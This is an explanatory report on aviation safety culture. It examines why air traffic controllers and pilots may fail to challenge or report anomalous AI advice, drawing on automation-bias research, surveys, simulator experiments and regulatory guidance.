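# Why people hesitate to challenge AI systems or report their anomalies in aviation, and what helps

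## What are safety culture and reporting, and what is an AI anomaly?

Aviation safety staff learn about many hazards from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics, who report what went wrong or looked odd. The staff search these reports for dangers that have not yet caused an accident. This practice developed to deal with human error, bad weather and broken equipment. AI systems now give advice in some of the same workplaces, and their odd behavior does not fit neatly into any of those categories.

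In a hypothetical case, an AI assistant recommends that a busy air traffic controller turn an aircraft towards a line of thunderstorms. The controller finds this odd, ignores it and gives the pilot a different heading. The controller doesn't file a report and would be surprised to be asked for one, because no aircraft came too close to another, nobody made a mistake, and the advice was fine for the rest of the afternoon. But a week later, a tired colleague could get a similar recommendation and accept it without having been warned.

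### Safety management and safety culture

Airlines, air traffic services and many other aviation organisations must run a safety management system (SMS), a set of policies and processes for finding hazards, controlling risks and checking that the controls work. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets this requirement, and regulators such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) put it into effect.

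An SMS has four components. Safety policy sets out the organisation's commitments and who is accountable for what. Safety risk management involves finding hazards, judging how likely and how serious their effects are, and choosing controls. Safety assurance uses monitoring, audits and investigations to check that the controls still work. Safety promotion covers training and communication.

In *The Role of Safety Management Systems*, Ziakkas, Bokas and Henneberry (2026) apply the four SMS components to AI. They want policy to state which decisions remain with people. Risk management should look for hazards in how people and AI work together as well as in equipment, and assurance should track both the AI's outputs and what operators do with them. Under promotion, they call for training on ambiguous or conflicting recommendations, and they also put reporting there. US regulations list the confidential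 employee reporting system under assurance, which seems the better place for it because an organisation can audit a monitoring tool for what it misses. Under either arrangement, the risk managers in the invented controller's organisation can't assess the hazard because nobody has told them about it.

An organisation can also have a complete SMS on paper that few people use. Safety culture is the set of shared values, beliefs and habits that decide how an organisation treats safety in practice, and reporting culture is the part of it that concerns whether people report errors, hazards and near misses. A committee of US experts, in the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024), traces the FAA's understanding of the subject to the psychologist James Reason. In a 1997 book Reason described an "informed" culture, one in which the people who run a system know what is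 going on inside it. It has four parts:

- a reporting culture, in which staff speak up about incidents and problems, their own mistakes included;
- a just culture, in which nobody is punished for acts in keeping with their experience and training, while gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated;
- a flexible culture, in which the organisation changes procedures that help to create errors;
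- a learning culture, in which it draws lessons from what people report and acts on them.

An organisation can be strong in some parts of safety culture and weaker in others. The National Academies describe a survey that the FAA's Office of Aviation Safety ran among its staff in late 2023. Officials there took the answers as a sign of strong reporting and just cultures, in which employees could speak up without fear of retribution. The results for learning were weaker. Leaders needed to explain their decisions better, and the office needed to share its lessons more widely. Only 37 per cent of staff replied, and the officials were interpreting results about their own office, so the survey is weak evidence of how good that culture was, but it does illustrate that an absence of fear is only one of several conditions for a safety culture.

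Surveys can also miss assumptions that affect whether staff report AI anomalies. The organisational psychologist Edgar Schein, whose theory the National Academies also use, described three levels of culture: visible things such as dress codes and rewards, stated values, and shared assumptions so familiar that people do not readily put them into words. The belief that odd software output is the software department's business would be one of these shared assumptions. Staff who hold it could truthfully say in a survey that they feel free to report, and still not report odd output from an AI system.

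### Where reports go

Safety reports are either mandatory or voluntary. The law requires people to report certain occurrences, such as an engine fire or two aircraft flying closer together than the minimum distance. In the European Union, Regulation 376/2014 gives individuals 72 hours to do so. Voluntary reports cover other hazards, errors and near misses. A report of the thunderstorm recommendation would normally be voluntary, because the controller ignored it and no occurrence followed. The industry therefore relies largely on voluntary reports to learn about AI anomalies that end well.

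In the United States, anyone in aviation can submit a report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run since 1976 with FAA funding. NASA staff remove names and other identifying details, and publish many of the reports in a searchable database. Airlines also run Aviation Safety Action Programs, in which a committee from the company, the FAA and usually a union reviews each employee's report and agrees what to do about it. The FAA's controllers have a similar programme. All of these programmes are voluntary and offer reporters some protection from punishment.

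European reports go through more steps. Staff usually report to their employer, the employer passes reports to the national authority, and the authority transfers them to the European Central Repository, a shared database of mandatory and voluntary reports. An event that drops out at the first step never reaches the repository.

Crews also record defects for maintenance staff in the aircraft's technical log. Maintenance staff can then replace a part without any safety analyst reading about the defect, unless the crew also files a safety report.

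### Anomalies, interaction hazards and failures

An AI anomaly is output or behaviour of an AI system that its user did not expect or thinks is wrong, whether or not any part has failed. The definition is based on the user's view because the user decides whether to report. A component failure is narrower. It occurs when a sensor, processor or piece of code stops meeting its specification, regardless of what anyone expected.

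The thunderstorm recommendation could have several explanations. The weather feed may have frozen, so that the assistant was working from storm positions an hour old. In that case, the controller saw the result of a component failure. If every component worked but the training data held few storms of that shape, there was an anomaly without a failure. The recommendation may even have been right, because a gap the controller could not see was opening between the storms. It would still be an anomaly worth reporting, since controllers will not follow good advice that looks absurd.

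A human–AI interaction hazard is a danger that arises from how a person and an AI system work together, even when each performs as designed. It can exist without an anomaly. For example, if the AI's advice is sound all summer, a controller may gradually stop checking it. There is no odd output to report, but the controller could miss bad advice when it comes. Ziakkas and colleagues give this loss of vigilance as one example, along with mismatches between how the AI works and how its operator believes it works, and uncertainty over who has the authority to decide.

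The line between anomaly and failure is harder to draw for AI than for a pump because the usual engineering methods are difficult to apply to AI. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* explains that in conventional design, engineers derive requirements for each small part from the requirements for the whole aircraft, and can show that the part meets them. They can't do this for a trained neural network, which may consist of thousands of numerical weights used in simple arithmetic, because no engineer can trace a given weight to a requirement. Engineers also usually list in advance how each part can fail and with what effect, but this is difficult for AI because its anomalous behaviour may not be identifiable beforehand. A user's confusion may therefore be the first evidence of a problem, so user reports matter more for AI than for machinery with well-known ways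 of breaking.

### What learning systems add to older automation

Pilots have long experienced automation surprise with older systems, in which automation does something its user did not expect. The boundary between AI and older automation is also not sharp. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) defines AI to include any technology that generates predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people, which covers hand-written expert systems as well as machine learning. The FAA wants problems between people and automation treated as human-factors and automation problems, and as AI problems only where AI brings a risk that other automation might not. On that view, decades of research on autopilots and warning systems still apply, and anyone who thinks AI is different should explain how.

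Ziakkas and colleagues name three: opacity, probabilistic output and adaptive learning.

Opacity is the "black box" problem. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA observes that the models' complexity makes them harder to verify than rule-based software. This may change less for pilots than it seems to, since few could ever read a flight computer's code, but it affects the engineers who investigate their reports. When a pilot reported strange behaviour in rule-based software, an engineer could in principle find the rule responsible. A learned model may have no such rule, so the person who receives the report may have no explanation to send back.

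Probabilistic outputs are estimates, and some will be wrong even when the system is working as intended. *The future is now* (2023), from the British air traffic service NATS, describes machine-learning forecasts of which flights will enter UK airspace, with an average accuracy of over 95 per cent. At 95 per cent, one prediction in twenty could be wrong without any fault in the system. A user who knows this has a reasonable excuse for dismissing a wrong answer, and it takes more than one wrong answer to show that the error rate has risen.

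Many deployed AI models stay fixed between updates, although the phrase "adaptive learning" suggests a machine that changes from hour to hour. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which developers train beforehand and is static in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation. It treats learning AI as a research topic, and it expects developers to put every new version of learned AI through safety assurance again. EASA likewise limits its 2024 guidance to models "frozen" at the time of approval.

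An AI model that is never updated can still become less reliable, because the conditions it works in change. Flight Safety Foundation's *Data and AI for Operational Safety* (2026) lists changes in procedures, aircraft, infrastructure and reporting habits as causes of this decline. It records discussions about AI in safety work among about 240 aviation professionals in Brussels in the summer of 2026. Updates can also cause problems, because they change the model itself. A controller who has learned an AI assistant's quirks may come back from leave to a version with different ones, and an update may remove an unreported anomaly before anyone has understood it.

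### Levels of AI, and the tools now in use

How much a person can do about an anomaly depends on how much the system does by itself. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, sets out four levels:

- **Level 0:** AI gathers and analyses information automatically, with no direct user interaction and no link to a decision.
- **Level 1:** AI assists a person who is taking in information, analysing it or deciding.
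- **Level 2:** AI and a person cooperate or collaborate, and the system can decide or act automatically under human oversight.
- **Level 3:** AI operates with limited or no human intervention in real time.

The thunderstorm assistant is a Level 1 system, which EASA's 2024 paper specifies as one where the user carries out every action. The controller can reject its advice simply by not acting on it. At Level 2 the system may already be acting, so the user has to override it by deliberately stopping or reversing the action. Doubt that is enough to make a user reject advice at Level 1 can therefore be too weak to make them override a Level 2 system.

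In that paper, EASA calls Level 2 "human-AI teaming", and Ziakkas and colleagues use the same language. The FAA objects to it. In its roadmap, it tells designers to treat AI as an algorithm or computer, arguing that describing AI as a person blurs responsibility and gives pilots a false idea of how it will malfunction. Participants at the Brussels meeting raised a similar worry and advised presenting AI as a tool, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. People may be less likely to report an AI's errors if they see it as a colleague, because they forgive a colleague's off day more readily than an instrument's wrong reading.

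Regulators have so far kept machine learning out of the most critical functions. In 2024 EASA announced that it would at first accept no machine-learning components at the highest assurance levels, which apply to functions whose failure would do the most harm. Guidance for Level 3 is still in draft. In June, EASA (2026) published a proposed text covering Level 3 and took comments until 12 August.

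The largest recent deployment is the FAA's SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories), launched on 21 September 2026. *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026) reports that it combines roughly 200 streams of data to help traffic managers anticipate congestion and weather disruption. The FAA's one-page summary, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, describes the problem it addresses: airlines and the agency often plan from different data on different timelines, so they may not discover conflicts until flights are at the gate, taxiing or in the air.

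SMART began over Washington, and by mid-November the FAA was extending it to the airspace of all 22 US en route centres, which handle aircraft between airports. Lawmakers had sought a pause in the Washington rollout (Pope, 2026, *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*) and were concerned about testing and oversight (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*). Critics of the $875 million programme think it will not solve the bigger problems of air traffic control (Rose, 2026, *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*). In its first weeks SMART helped to reroute 180 flights, or three or four a day, saving each an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel (Slashdot, 2026, *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion*). These figures measure efficiency but not how often traffic managers thought the advice odd.

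Other tools attract less attention. The FAA notes that ACAS X, the latest set of standards for airborne collision avoidance, uses risk models developed through machine learning. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that safety offices already use AI to support reporting, occurrence analysis, monitoring, training and decision-making. Ziakkas and colleagues say that Turkish Airlines, the Lufthansa Group and the Greek airline Sky Express have planned or begun to use AI analytics in their safety management.

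Most tools meant to assist controllers during live traffic are still on trial. Euronews (2024) described a trial at Heathrow of an AI aid that labels aircraft for tower controllers. NATS had by then tested it on more than 40,000 flights and was aiming for a digital backup tower by 2027. *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control*, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), presents a "digital controller" meant to let one person do radar work that now takes more than one. DLR has run validation exercises with European controllers. Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, reports that eight controllers in a European research project called JARVIS tried out a digital assistant for resolving conflicts between aircraft. The FAA's SMART project is further from that kind of work. *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence* (Ogozalek and Pawlyk, 2026) quotes a participant as saying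 that it does not focus on "safety critical functions". The invented controller's situation is therefore slightly ahead of everyday practice, which is one reason direct evidence on how people treat such advice is scarce.

### The claim about reluctance

In their discussion, Ziakkas and colleagues write that bringing AI into safety-critical work "can create reluctance" among staff to challenge automated systems, or to report anomalies that seem to them technical rather than operational. They cite no source for this claim. They also argue that a mature safety culture must recognise human–AI interaction as a legitimate safety concern and encourage staff to report unexpected AI behaviour. Ziakkas works at Coventry University, Henneberry at Purdue University and Bokas at Sky Express, one of the three airlines the paper uses as examples.

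Ziakkas and colleagues carried out a literature and regulatory analysis. They reviewed work on aviation safety, human factors, automation and AI, then read ICAO, FAA and EASA documents for assumptions about predictable systems and human accountability. Finally, for each of the four SMS components, they noted the hazards AI might bring and the changes the component might need. The paper uses the airlines as illustrations and does not claim to generalise from them. They argue that the reluctance exists, but they did not measure it through questionnaires, simulator sessions or counts of reports.

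The paper justifies its approach by comparing it with earlier research on complex systems for which experimental or quantitative methods are not yet feasible. That seems too pessimistic, because a team that can test a conflict-resolution assistant with eight controllers can also include some bad advice and record who follows it. Airlines could also start to collect the indicators the paper proposes, such as trends in override rates. The paper's claim is also modest, since "can create" would be true if only a few people held back. It is harder to establish how common the reluctance is, and whether AI causes more of it than older automation or a difficult captain does.

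The sentence also joins two behaviours that may have different causes. People fail to challenge an AI system during the operation, often within seconds, when they accept output they should have questioned, whereas they fail to report afterwards, at a desk, when they have time to think and other things to do. The invented controller challenged the advice but did not report it. "Reluctance" may be the wrong word for not reporting, because someone who regards the odd recommendation as a software matter might feel no reluctance and simply never think of filing a safety report.

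A controller who accepts bad advice from an AI tool without noticing anything wrong has nothing to report, however good the reporting culture is. A low number of reports may therefore mean that the tool works well, that its users notice errors but don't report them, or that they don't notice the errors.

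## Why do people hesitate to challenge an automated system?

Three controllers might follow the same recommendation from an automated assistant, to turn an aircraft towards a line of thunderstorms, for different reasons. The first is busy with another aircraft and passes on the heading without checking the weather. The second sees the storms but assumes the assistant has more recent data than her own display. The third is sure the advice is wrong, but his supervisor thinks highly of the assistant, and rejecting a recommendation takes several extra keystrokes in the busiest ten minutes of the shift.

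The radar recording would look the same in all three cases, but the controllers need different kinds of help. The one who didn't look needs fewer simultaneous tasks, or a display that makes the storms hard to miss. Encouragement to speak up wouldn't help him. The controller who doubted herself needs something to check the advice against, such as when the assistant last received weather data. The controller who was sure needs a quick way to reject advice and a supervisor who will listen. When Ziakkas and colleagues write of reluctance to challenge automated systems, "reluctance" describes doubt and silence but not a failure to notice, which is where much of the research on automation begins.

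### Complacency and automation bias

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on two problems that researchers had usually treated separately. Complacency means watching a system less closely than one should. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated cue instead of checking for oneself. It can lead people to miss a problem because the system did not flag it, or to act on wrong advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, cites older evidence of both errors from aviation and other monitoring work that used non-AI automation.

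Parasuraman and Manzey explain both problems through attention. A user comes to trust a system that works well for months. When several tasks compete for attention, the user watches the automated one less to make time for manual work, and gradually loses track of what the automation is doing. If it then fails, the user may miss the failure or act on the wrong output. Usually it doesn't fail, so not checking has no bad consequences and becomes a habit, known as "learned carelessness". A single visible error can break the habit by sharply reducing the user's trust.

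Workload is an important part of this explanation, because the review found complacency when people had several tasks at once. A controller handling two aircraft might catch bad advice that they would miss when handling fifteen. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) reports a small US Army experiment in which 17 military aviators did a computer-based set of flying tasks, four of which could be automated. The aviators were more likely to accept the system's prompts to turn on the automation when their mental workload was higher. This was conventional automation, and accepting a prompt was often sensible because the automation improved their scores. But people who accept a system's suggestions most readily when they are busy do so when they have the least time to check them.

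### The sensemaking model

De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, compare this explanation with a newer one by Rankin, Woltjer and Field, based on interviews with 20 airline pilots about times they had felt surprised. In the newer model, pilots work with a "frame", an understanding of the situation that shapes what they expect and where they look. They are surprised when they observe something that doesn't fit the frame.

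When something surprises pilots, they may keep the frame and explain the odd observation away, perhaps as a faulty sensor. They may also extend the frame to cover the new fact, compare several explanations, or switch to another frame. If nothing fits and time is short, they can stop looking for an explanation and go back to something they understand, for example by switching off the automation and flying by hand. Their actions change what the aircraft does, which gives them something new to interpret.

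The sensemaking model helps explain how attentive people can miss a problem. Suppose a crew forgets to engage the second autopilot during an approach and then has to abandon the landing. On some aircraft the first autopilot then disconnects, but the nose still rises because of how the autopilot had trimmed the aircraft earlier. The crew expected the autopilot to raise the nose, so they have no reason to suspect that it has disconnected. An investigator who favours the first model might call this complacency, but under the sensemaking model, the crew looked at the right thing and saw what they expected.

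The choice of model affects what an airline would do about it. Parasuraman and Manzey want to make users more resistant to complacency, whereas Rankin and colleagues want to prepare crews for surprises by training them on ambiguous and conflicting information. De Boer and Dekker add that designers may need to change automation that pilots persistently misunderstand. The two models overlap, and de Boer and Dekker concede that the first model can treat looking without seeing as a form of biased attention. They therefore looked for points where the models' predictions differ.

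### What Dutch airline pilots remembered

Their evidence came from an earlier survey by de Boer and Karel Hurts, in which 200 airline pilots anonymously answered 20 questions on paper or online. The researchers recruited them through the Dutch Airline Pilots Association, pilots' websites and pre-flight briefings. Just over half were captains. The median age was 38, and the median flying experience was 7,500 hours. The questionnaire asked each pilot to describe the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?"

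Pilots had such surprises about three times a year. In 90 per cent of cases the aircraft did not enter an undesired state, such as a wrong speed or height, and only one case led to reported damage. De Boer and Dekker estimate that a pilot has a surprise serious enough to report about once every three years. De Boer and Hurts (2017), in *Automation surprise*, use the same survey but put it at once every one to three years, so between one in nine and one in three surprises would be reportable. They also found that surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex flight control modes and on duty periods of over eight hours.

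De Boer and Dekker then compared pilots' answers about their most recent surprise with what they thought each model would predict. The 180 pilots who described an event could name several causes for it.

| Question | Complacency model | Sensemaking model | Pilots' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did trust in the automation fall afterwards? | Often considerably | Not necessarily | 59% reported no change; 9% reported a fall of 4 or more on a 6-point scale |
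| How did the surprise come to light? | Through an alert or a colleague | Through the pilot's own realisation | 89% noticed it themselves; 7% had an alert; 5% heard from the other pilot |
| What caused it? | Too much trust and lost awareness of the situation | Too little knowledge of the automation in that context | 63% named system malfunction, 24% wrong manual input and 19% lack of system knowledge; 38 pilots named too much trust and 25 named lost awareness |

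De Boer and Dekker conclude that the sensemaking model fits better on all three points. Their argument about causes depends on how they interpret the answer "system malfunction". They reason that certified aircraft systems seldom break, so most of the pilots who chose that answer had probably misunderstood a system that was working as designed. Pilots also rated how often each cause contributes to surprises in general, from 1 (never) to 6 (very often). Wrong manual input averaged 3.4 and lack of knowledge 3.1, compared with 2.9 for too much trust and 2.6 for lost awareness.

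The survey is valuable because it covers routine flights, but it can't decide between the two models. The most serious problem is with the question about how the surprise came to light, because pilots can answer it only for surprises they noticed. A pilot who flew an entire approach in the wrong mode without finding out would have nothing to report, and the complacency model is largely about flights of that kind. De Boer and Dekker consider that pilots may better remember surprises they resolved themselves, or may take the credit to protect their self-esteem, although they find this explanation slightly far-fetched. They don't discuss surprises that nobody noticed.

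The answers about trust could support either model. Parasuraman and Manzey hold that one contradiction may reduce trust considerably, but a pilot who has had three surprises a year for a decade has probably already adjusted their trust to allow for more. A pilot whose trust stays the same after the automation behaves strangely might even be showing the overtrust that worries Parasuraman and Manzey. What people say about trust also doesn't reliably match what they do. Ranes and colleagues measured aviators' general tendency to trust technology and their trust after each trial, and neither predicted how much they used the automation. With 17 participants, the study could have missed a moderate link, but de Boer and Dekker acknowledge the same mismatch in earlier research.

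De Boer and Dekker's comparison of causes mixes two denominators. Their 12 per cent for too much trust is a share of the 315 causes that pilots named, but their 63 per cent for malfunction is a share of the 180 events. Counted by event, too much trust comes to 21 per cent. If their 19 per cent for lack of knowledge is also a share of events, pilots blamed too much trust slightly more often than lack of knowledge. The result then depends almost entirely on treating "malfunction" as misunderstanding, and the survey had no independent record of what the aircraft had done. People also cannot easily report their own complacency.

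The statistical tests don't help either. They show that the answers were not spread evenly across the options, which neither model had predicted anyway.

It seems more useful to treat the models as describing different moments. Parasuraman and Manzey explain why someone may not be looking when the automation goes wrong, and Rankin and colleagues explain what people do after they notice something odd. The survey is good evidence that such observations are common and usually harmless, and that people can make them and still trust the automation. To learn how often people miss an error entirely, researchers have to introduce the errors themselves.

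### Experiments with wrong advice

In aviation, such experiments depend on simulators. Air traffic controllers already use many support tools, but according to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), no system in operation automates their decisions, despite more than fifty years of research. The closest is Eurocontrol's ARGOS prototype, which uses rules of thumb rather than recent AI techniques.

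Some recent trials with professionals have focused on other questions. *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, published by CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, describes a trial in which 21 commercial pilots used an AI cockpit assistant in a simulator in September and October 2025. The assistant came from the JARVIS project, which also produced the conflict-resolution assistant that eight controllers tried. The researchers wanted to know how much pilots need to be told about the AI to trust it, and how the assistant affects their workload and situational awareness. However, a pilot can feel well informed and comfortable with an assistant and still follow it when it is wrong.

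In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025) gave 192 participants a simulated air traffic task with one or both of two aids. One aid highlighted pairs of aircraft that were on course to conflict or pass very close, and left the participant to resolve the conflict. The other resolved conflicts itself. The automation failed once for each participant.

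When only the resolving aid failed, participants who had both aids detected the failure 23.6 seconds faster than people who had the resolving aid alone, and their miss rate was 8 percentage points lower. The highlighting still worked and drew their attention to the unresolved conflict. But when both aids failed, the miss rate was 15 points higher than with the resolving aid alone, and among people who had only the highlighting it was 42 points higher. Bowden and colleagues infer that participants had come to rely on the highlights to tell them where to look.

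This is the clearest recent evidence for a failure to notice, but it complicates the obvious remedy of adding a second source of information, which helps only while that source remains reliable. If an AI assistant and the storm display use the same frozen weather feed, a controller who compares them will find that they agree. The participants may have behaved differently from experienced controllers. A related experiment from the same university, *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, used 204 undergraduates with an average age of 21.

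Outside aviation, *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes a laboratory task in which people chose a manoeuvre to the left or right with advice from an automated aid. They followed the aid in 75.3 per cent of trials when it was right and in 56.6 per cent when it recommended the worse manoeuvre. Somebody who ignored the aid and guessed would match it about half the time, and the participants were clearly detecting some of the errors. A more transparent version of the aid made no reliable difference. If anything, people followed wrong advice more often with it, in 60.6 per cent of trials against 51.3 per cent with the less transparent version. This gives little support to the hope that explanations alone will help people spot bad advice.

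In some settings people are more inclined to ignore AI than to defer to it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares how members of the American public and cadets at the US Military Academy respond to advice from an AI decision aid. The public followed wrong advice in 9.0 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed wrong advice. The experiment did not test whether people overlook problems that an AI fails to mention.

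Acceptance rates of 57, 9 and 4 per cent come from tasks too different to average meaningfully. The kind of participant seems to matter a great deal. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers, who had no stake in the task and good reason to finish quickly. Evidence of bias was much weaker when experts worked on tasks from their own jobs, as they did in all four studies that found no bias. The review covers only a few studies, but it is a reason not to apply figures from students and crowd workers directly to pilots.

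None of these experiments measures how often working pilots or controllers accept wrong AI advice. A simulation in *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* has most of what such a test would need. It runs in eight-minute phases, starting with high automation, then dropping to today's level, then returning to high automation with malfunctions. Participants handle more than fifteen aircraft on average and up to three conflicts at a time, and one tool solves conflicts by changing aircraft speed. Researchers could use a similar design to count how many bad solutions controllers accept, and ask them afterwards which ones they had noticed.

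### Doubting one's own judgement

That question afterwards is important because an accepted error doesn't show whether the person missed it or noticed it but trusted the machine anyway. *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (2025) gives some idea of how people respond to this kind of doubt. False GPS signals gave pilots navigation data that conflicted with their other information. All of them appeared to assume at first that a radio or navigation instrument had failed. Many then looked for evidence to confirm their first idea, which was often wrong. The study didn't involve AI, but the pilots had to decide whether to believe a machine that was usually right.

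Less experienced pilots handled this worse, often overestimating the reliability of the GPS despite visible inconsistencies, even though student pilots reported less confidence than others. This may be because a student who doubts both the GPS and his own reading of the map finds it easier to give up his own reading. More experienced pilots were more likely to radio someone when uncertain, which gave them an independent opinion. The study also gives some support to de Boer and Dekker's reading of "malfunction", since people often seem to blame the equipment first, whatever the actual cause.

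Experienced staff can work safely with tools they only partly trust. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of UK air traffic controllers, found that their existing tools were not dependable in all circumstances. Controllers had learned from experience and from colleagues on their watch when each tool was reliable, and they had workarounds for when it wasn't. A controller who knows that an assistant handles scattered storms badly has little reason to doubt herself when it suggests routing an aircraft through one.

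This knowledge takes time to build, and AI may make it harder to acquire. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) argues that pilots will not be able to follow an AI's reasoning, however much theoretical training they have, unless the system also explains it. It also predicts that pilots will reject advice from an assistant they have not come to trust. Users who are unsure can therefore doubt the machine as well as their own judgement, which fits the finding that the public and the cadets rejected good advice more often than they accepted bad advice. UK controllers learned the weak spots of their tools without understanding every line of code, so opacity need not prevent this kind of learning, and frequent updates may be a bigger obstacle.

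Workarounds have a long history in aviation. The Australian Bureau of Air Safety Investigation's *Advanced Technology Aircraft Safety Survey Report* (1998) describes controllers in Sydney who had noticed that highly automated aircraft were slow to leave a holding pattern because crews had to reprogram the flight computer. Some controllers began to give the crew a heading to fly first, then later cleared the aircraft direct to its next point. They were sure of the problem and dealt with it without hesitation. But this kind of workaround leaves the automation unchanged, and a new controller has to discover the problem or hear about it from a colleague.

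### Speaking up to people and to machines

In a two-pilot cockpit or a control room, someone who is sure the automation is wrong often also has to convince another person. Research on aircrew has long treated this as a problem of rank, in which a first officer, the junior pilot, hesitates to correct a captain. What happens after the first officer speaks also matters. Reader and Gillespie (2025), in *Safety listening in high‐risk situations*, used 45 transcripts of flight-deck conversation from before crashes and near misses to examine how crew members responded when a colleague raised a concern.

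Researchers found that crews who engaged with a concern could build a shared, accurate picture of the developing danger, and so possibly avert an accident. They argue that investigators learn more from how listeners respond than from attitudes towards speaking up. For example, a captain may sincerely welcome challenges in a questionnaire, then answer a warning with "yes, fine" and continue the approach.

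Transcripts record only what people said, so a first officer who notices a problem and keeps quiet looks the same as one who never saw it. All 45 transcripts also came from flights that crashed or nearly did, so they can't show how often crews ignore warnings on ordinary flights. In the Dutch survey, respondents said the other pilot had pointed out only 5 per cent of surprises. The other pilot may have kept quiet, or the respondent may usually have noticed first.

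People may defer to a machine for some of the same reasons they defer to a captain. A first officer may assume that the captain knows better. Similarly, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, users sometimes follow an automated system's wrong advice because they believe its judgement is better than their own. The report describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct errors if they viewed AI favourably or if a correction took extra effort. The effect of effort has little to do with deference, so an awkward override procedure could keep people from acting even when they are sure the system is wrong.

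Other reasons for staying silent with colleagues apply less readily to machines, which cannot take offence, hold a grudge or write a junior colleague a poor assessment. The experiment with the West Point cadets also gives some reason to doubt that habits of obedience transfer to AI. The cadets live in a strict hierarchy, yet they followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the public did. This is weak evidence, because the cadets also differ from the public in age, education and training. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* notes that users of advanced language models can feel as if they are dealing with a person, so social reasons for silence might apply more to conversational assistants.

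People may defer less to the machine than to the people who support its use. The controller in the opening example worries about a supervisor who likes the assistant, and another might worry about being blamed for overriding it. Airlines already train crews to use one another's knowledge and voice concerns to colleagues, through crew resource management. A first officer can tell a captain "I don't think the assistant has the current weather" just as she would mention a low fuel reading, and the captain needs to engage with the remark in the same way. But if she rejects the assistant's advice on her own and the system can't respond to her reasons, she gets none of the benefit that Reader and Gillespie found in an engaged listener, and she still doesn't know whether she was right.

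### What training can achieve

Training is the usual answer to all these problems, and aviation has relied on it for decades, with mixed results for older automation. De Boer and Dekker cite a 2013 report by the US Commercial Aviation Safety Team on errors with flight management systems, the computers that guide an aircraft along its route. The team thought training could improve, but said of these errors that "it has not been possible to mitigate them completely through training". It attributed this to the systems' complexity and called for other measures as well.

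Pilots in training usually know which abnormal events to expect. Casner and colleagues (2013) found that pilots quickly recognised and handled these events in the familiar training scenario, but did not recognise similar events or recall the right response in a different context. An annual simulator session on AI errors might therefore not prepare pilots for errors that arise unexpectedly in flight.

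The sensemaking model suggests a different kind of exercise, with an ambiguous situation that no checklist quite fits. Mohrmann and Field (2026), in *Training sensemaking for the modern flight deck*, tried this with flight crews. The training increased contingency-management behaviours, such as preparing for more than one way the situation might develop. Crews that performed better also tended to manage their immediate time efficiently before starting to solve the problem and to spend longer dealing with uncertainties, but these links with performance were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The experiment shows that training can change what crews do when they are uncertain, but gives only weak evidence that they fly better as a result. Mohrmann and Field suggest following crews over a longer period.

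The experiments above suggest that instruction alone will not be enough to ensure effective cross-checking. A busy controller may know that she should check each recommendation and still not have time, and Bowden and colleagues' participants missed failures when the cue they relied on disappeared. Trainers could instead copy the way UK controllers learn about their tools. They could collect real examples of an assistant's bad advice, mix them with good advice in simulator traffic, and let controllers find out where it tends to go wrong. They would have to repeat this after significant updates. Trainers could also measure whether controllers then catch more errors at work.

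Taking over from automation is a separate skill, and doing it quickly isn't always right. Australian investigators praised a Qantas crew's manual flying after system faults made their aircraft pitch down, while Canadian investigators suggested that an Air Canada crew's manual response to wake turbulence had contributed to an incident. Pilots disagree about when to take over. Some take manual control as soon as the automation confuses them, and others prefer to wait a moment because the automation may be handling the disturbance better than they could. A course that only taught people to challenge automation more often would also lead them to reject more good advice. The public and the West Point cadets already rejected good advice more often than they accepted bad advice.

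## Why are AI anomalies treated as technical faults and not as operational hazards?

A controller who rejects odd advice from an AI assistant still has to decide whether to report it, and to whom. Ziakkas and colleagues suspect that staff will hold back anomalies they perceive as "technical rather than operational". This implies that people classify an anomaly before acting on it. Aviation's paperwork encourages this classification because faults and hazards go to different offices on different forms.

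### Two routes for one oddity

On an aircraft, the technical route starts when a pilot records a defect in the technical log. A maintenance engineer reads the entry before the next departure and needs to know what is broken and whether the aircraft may fly. The engineer closes the entry after repairing the part, finding nothing wrong with it, or postponing the work where the rules allow. A persistent fault may be referred to the manufacturer. Controllers don't have an aircraft log, but they can call technical support or record a fault for engineers to examine later.

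A safety report goes to the safety office, where an analyst wants to know how the event could have ended, whether it has happened to anyone else and what would prevent a worse version. The UK CAA's *Safety reporting and Just Culture* explains that the regulator uses the data from each report to find trends and, if necessary, put mitigations in place.

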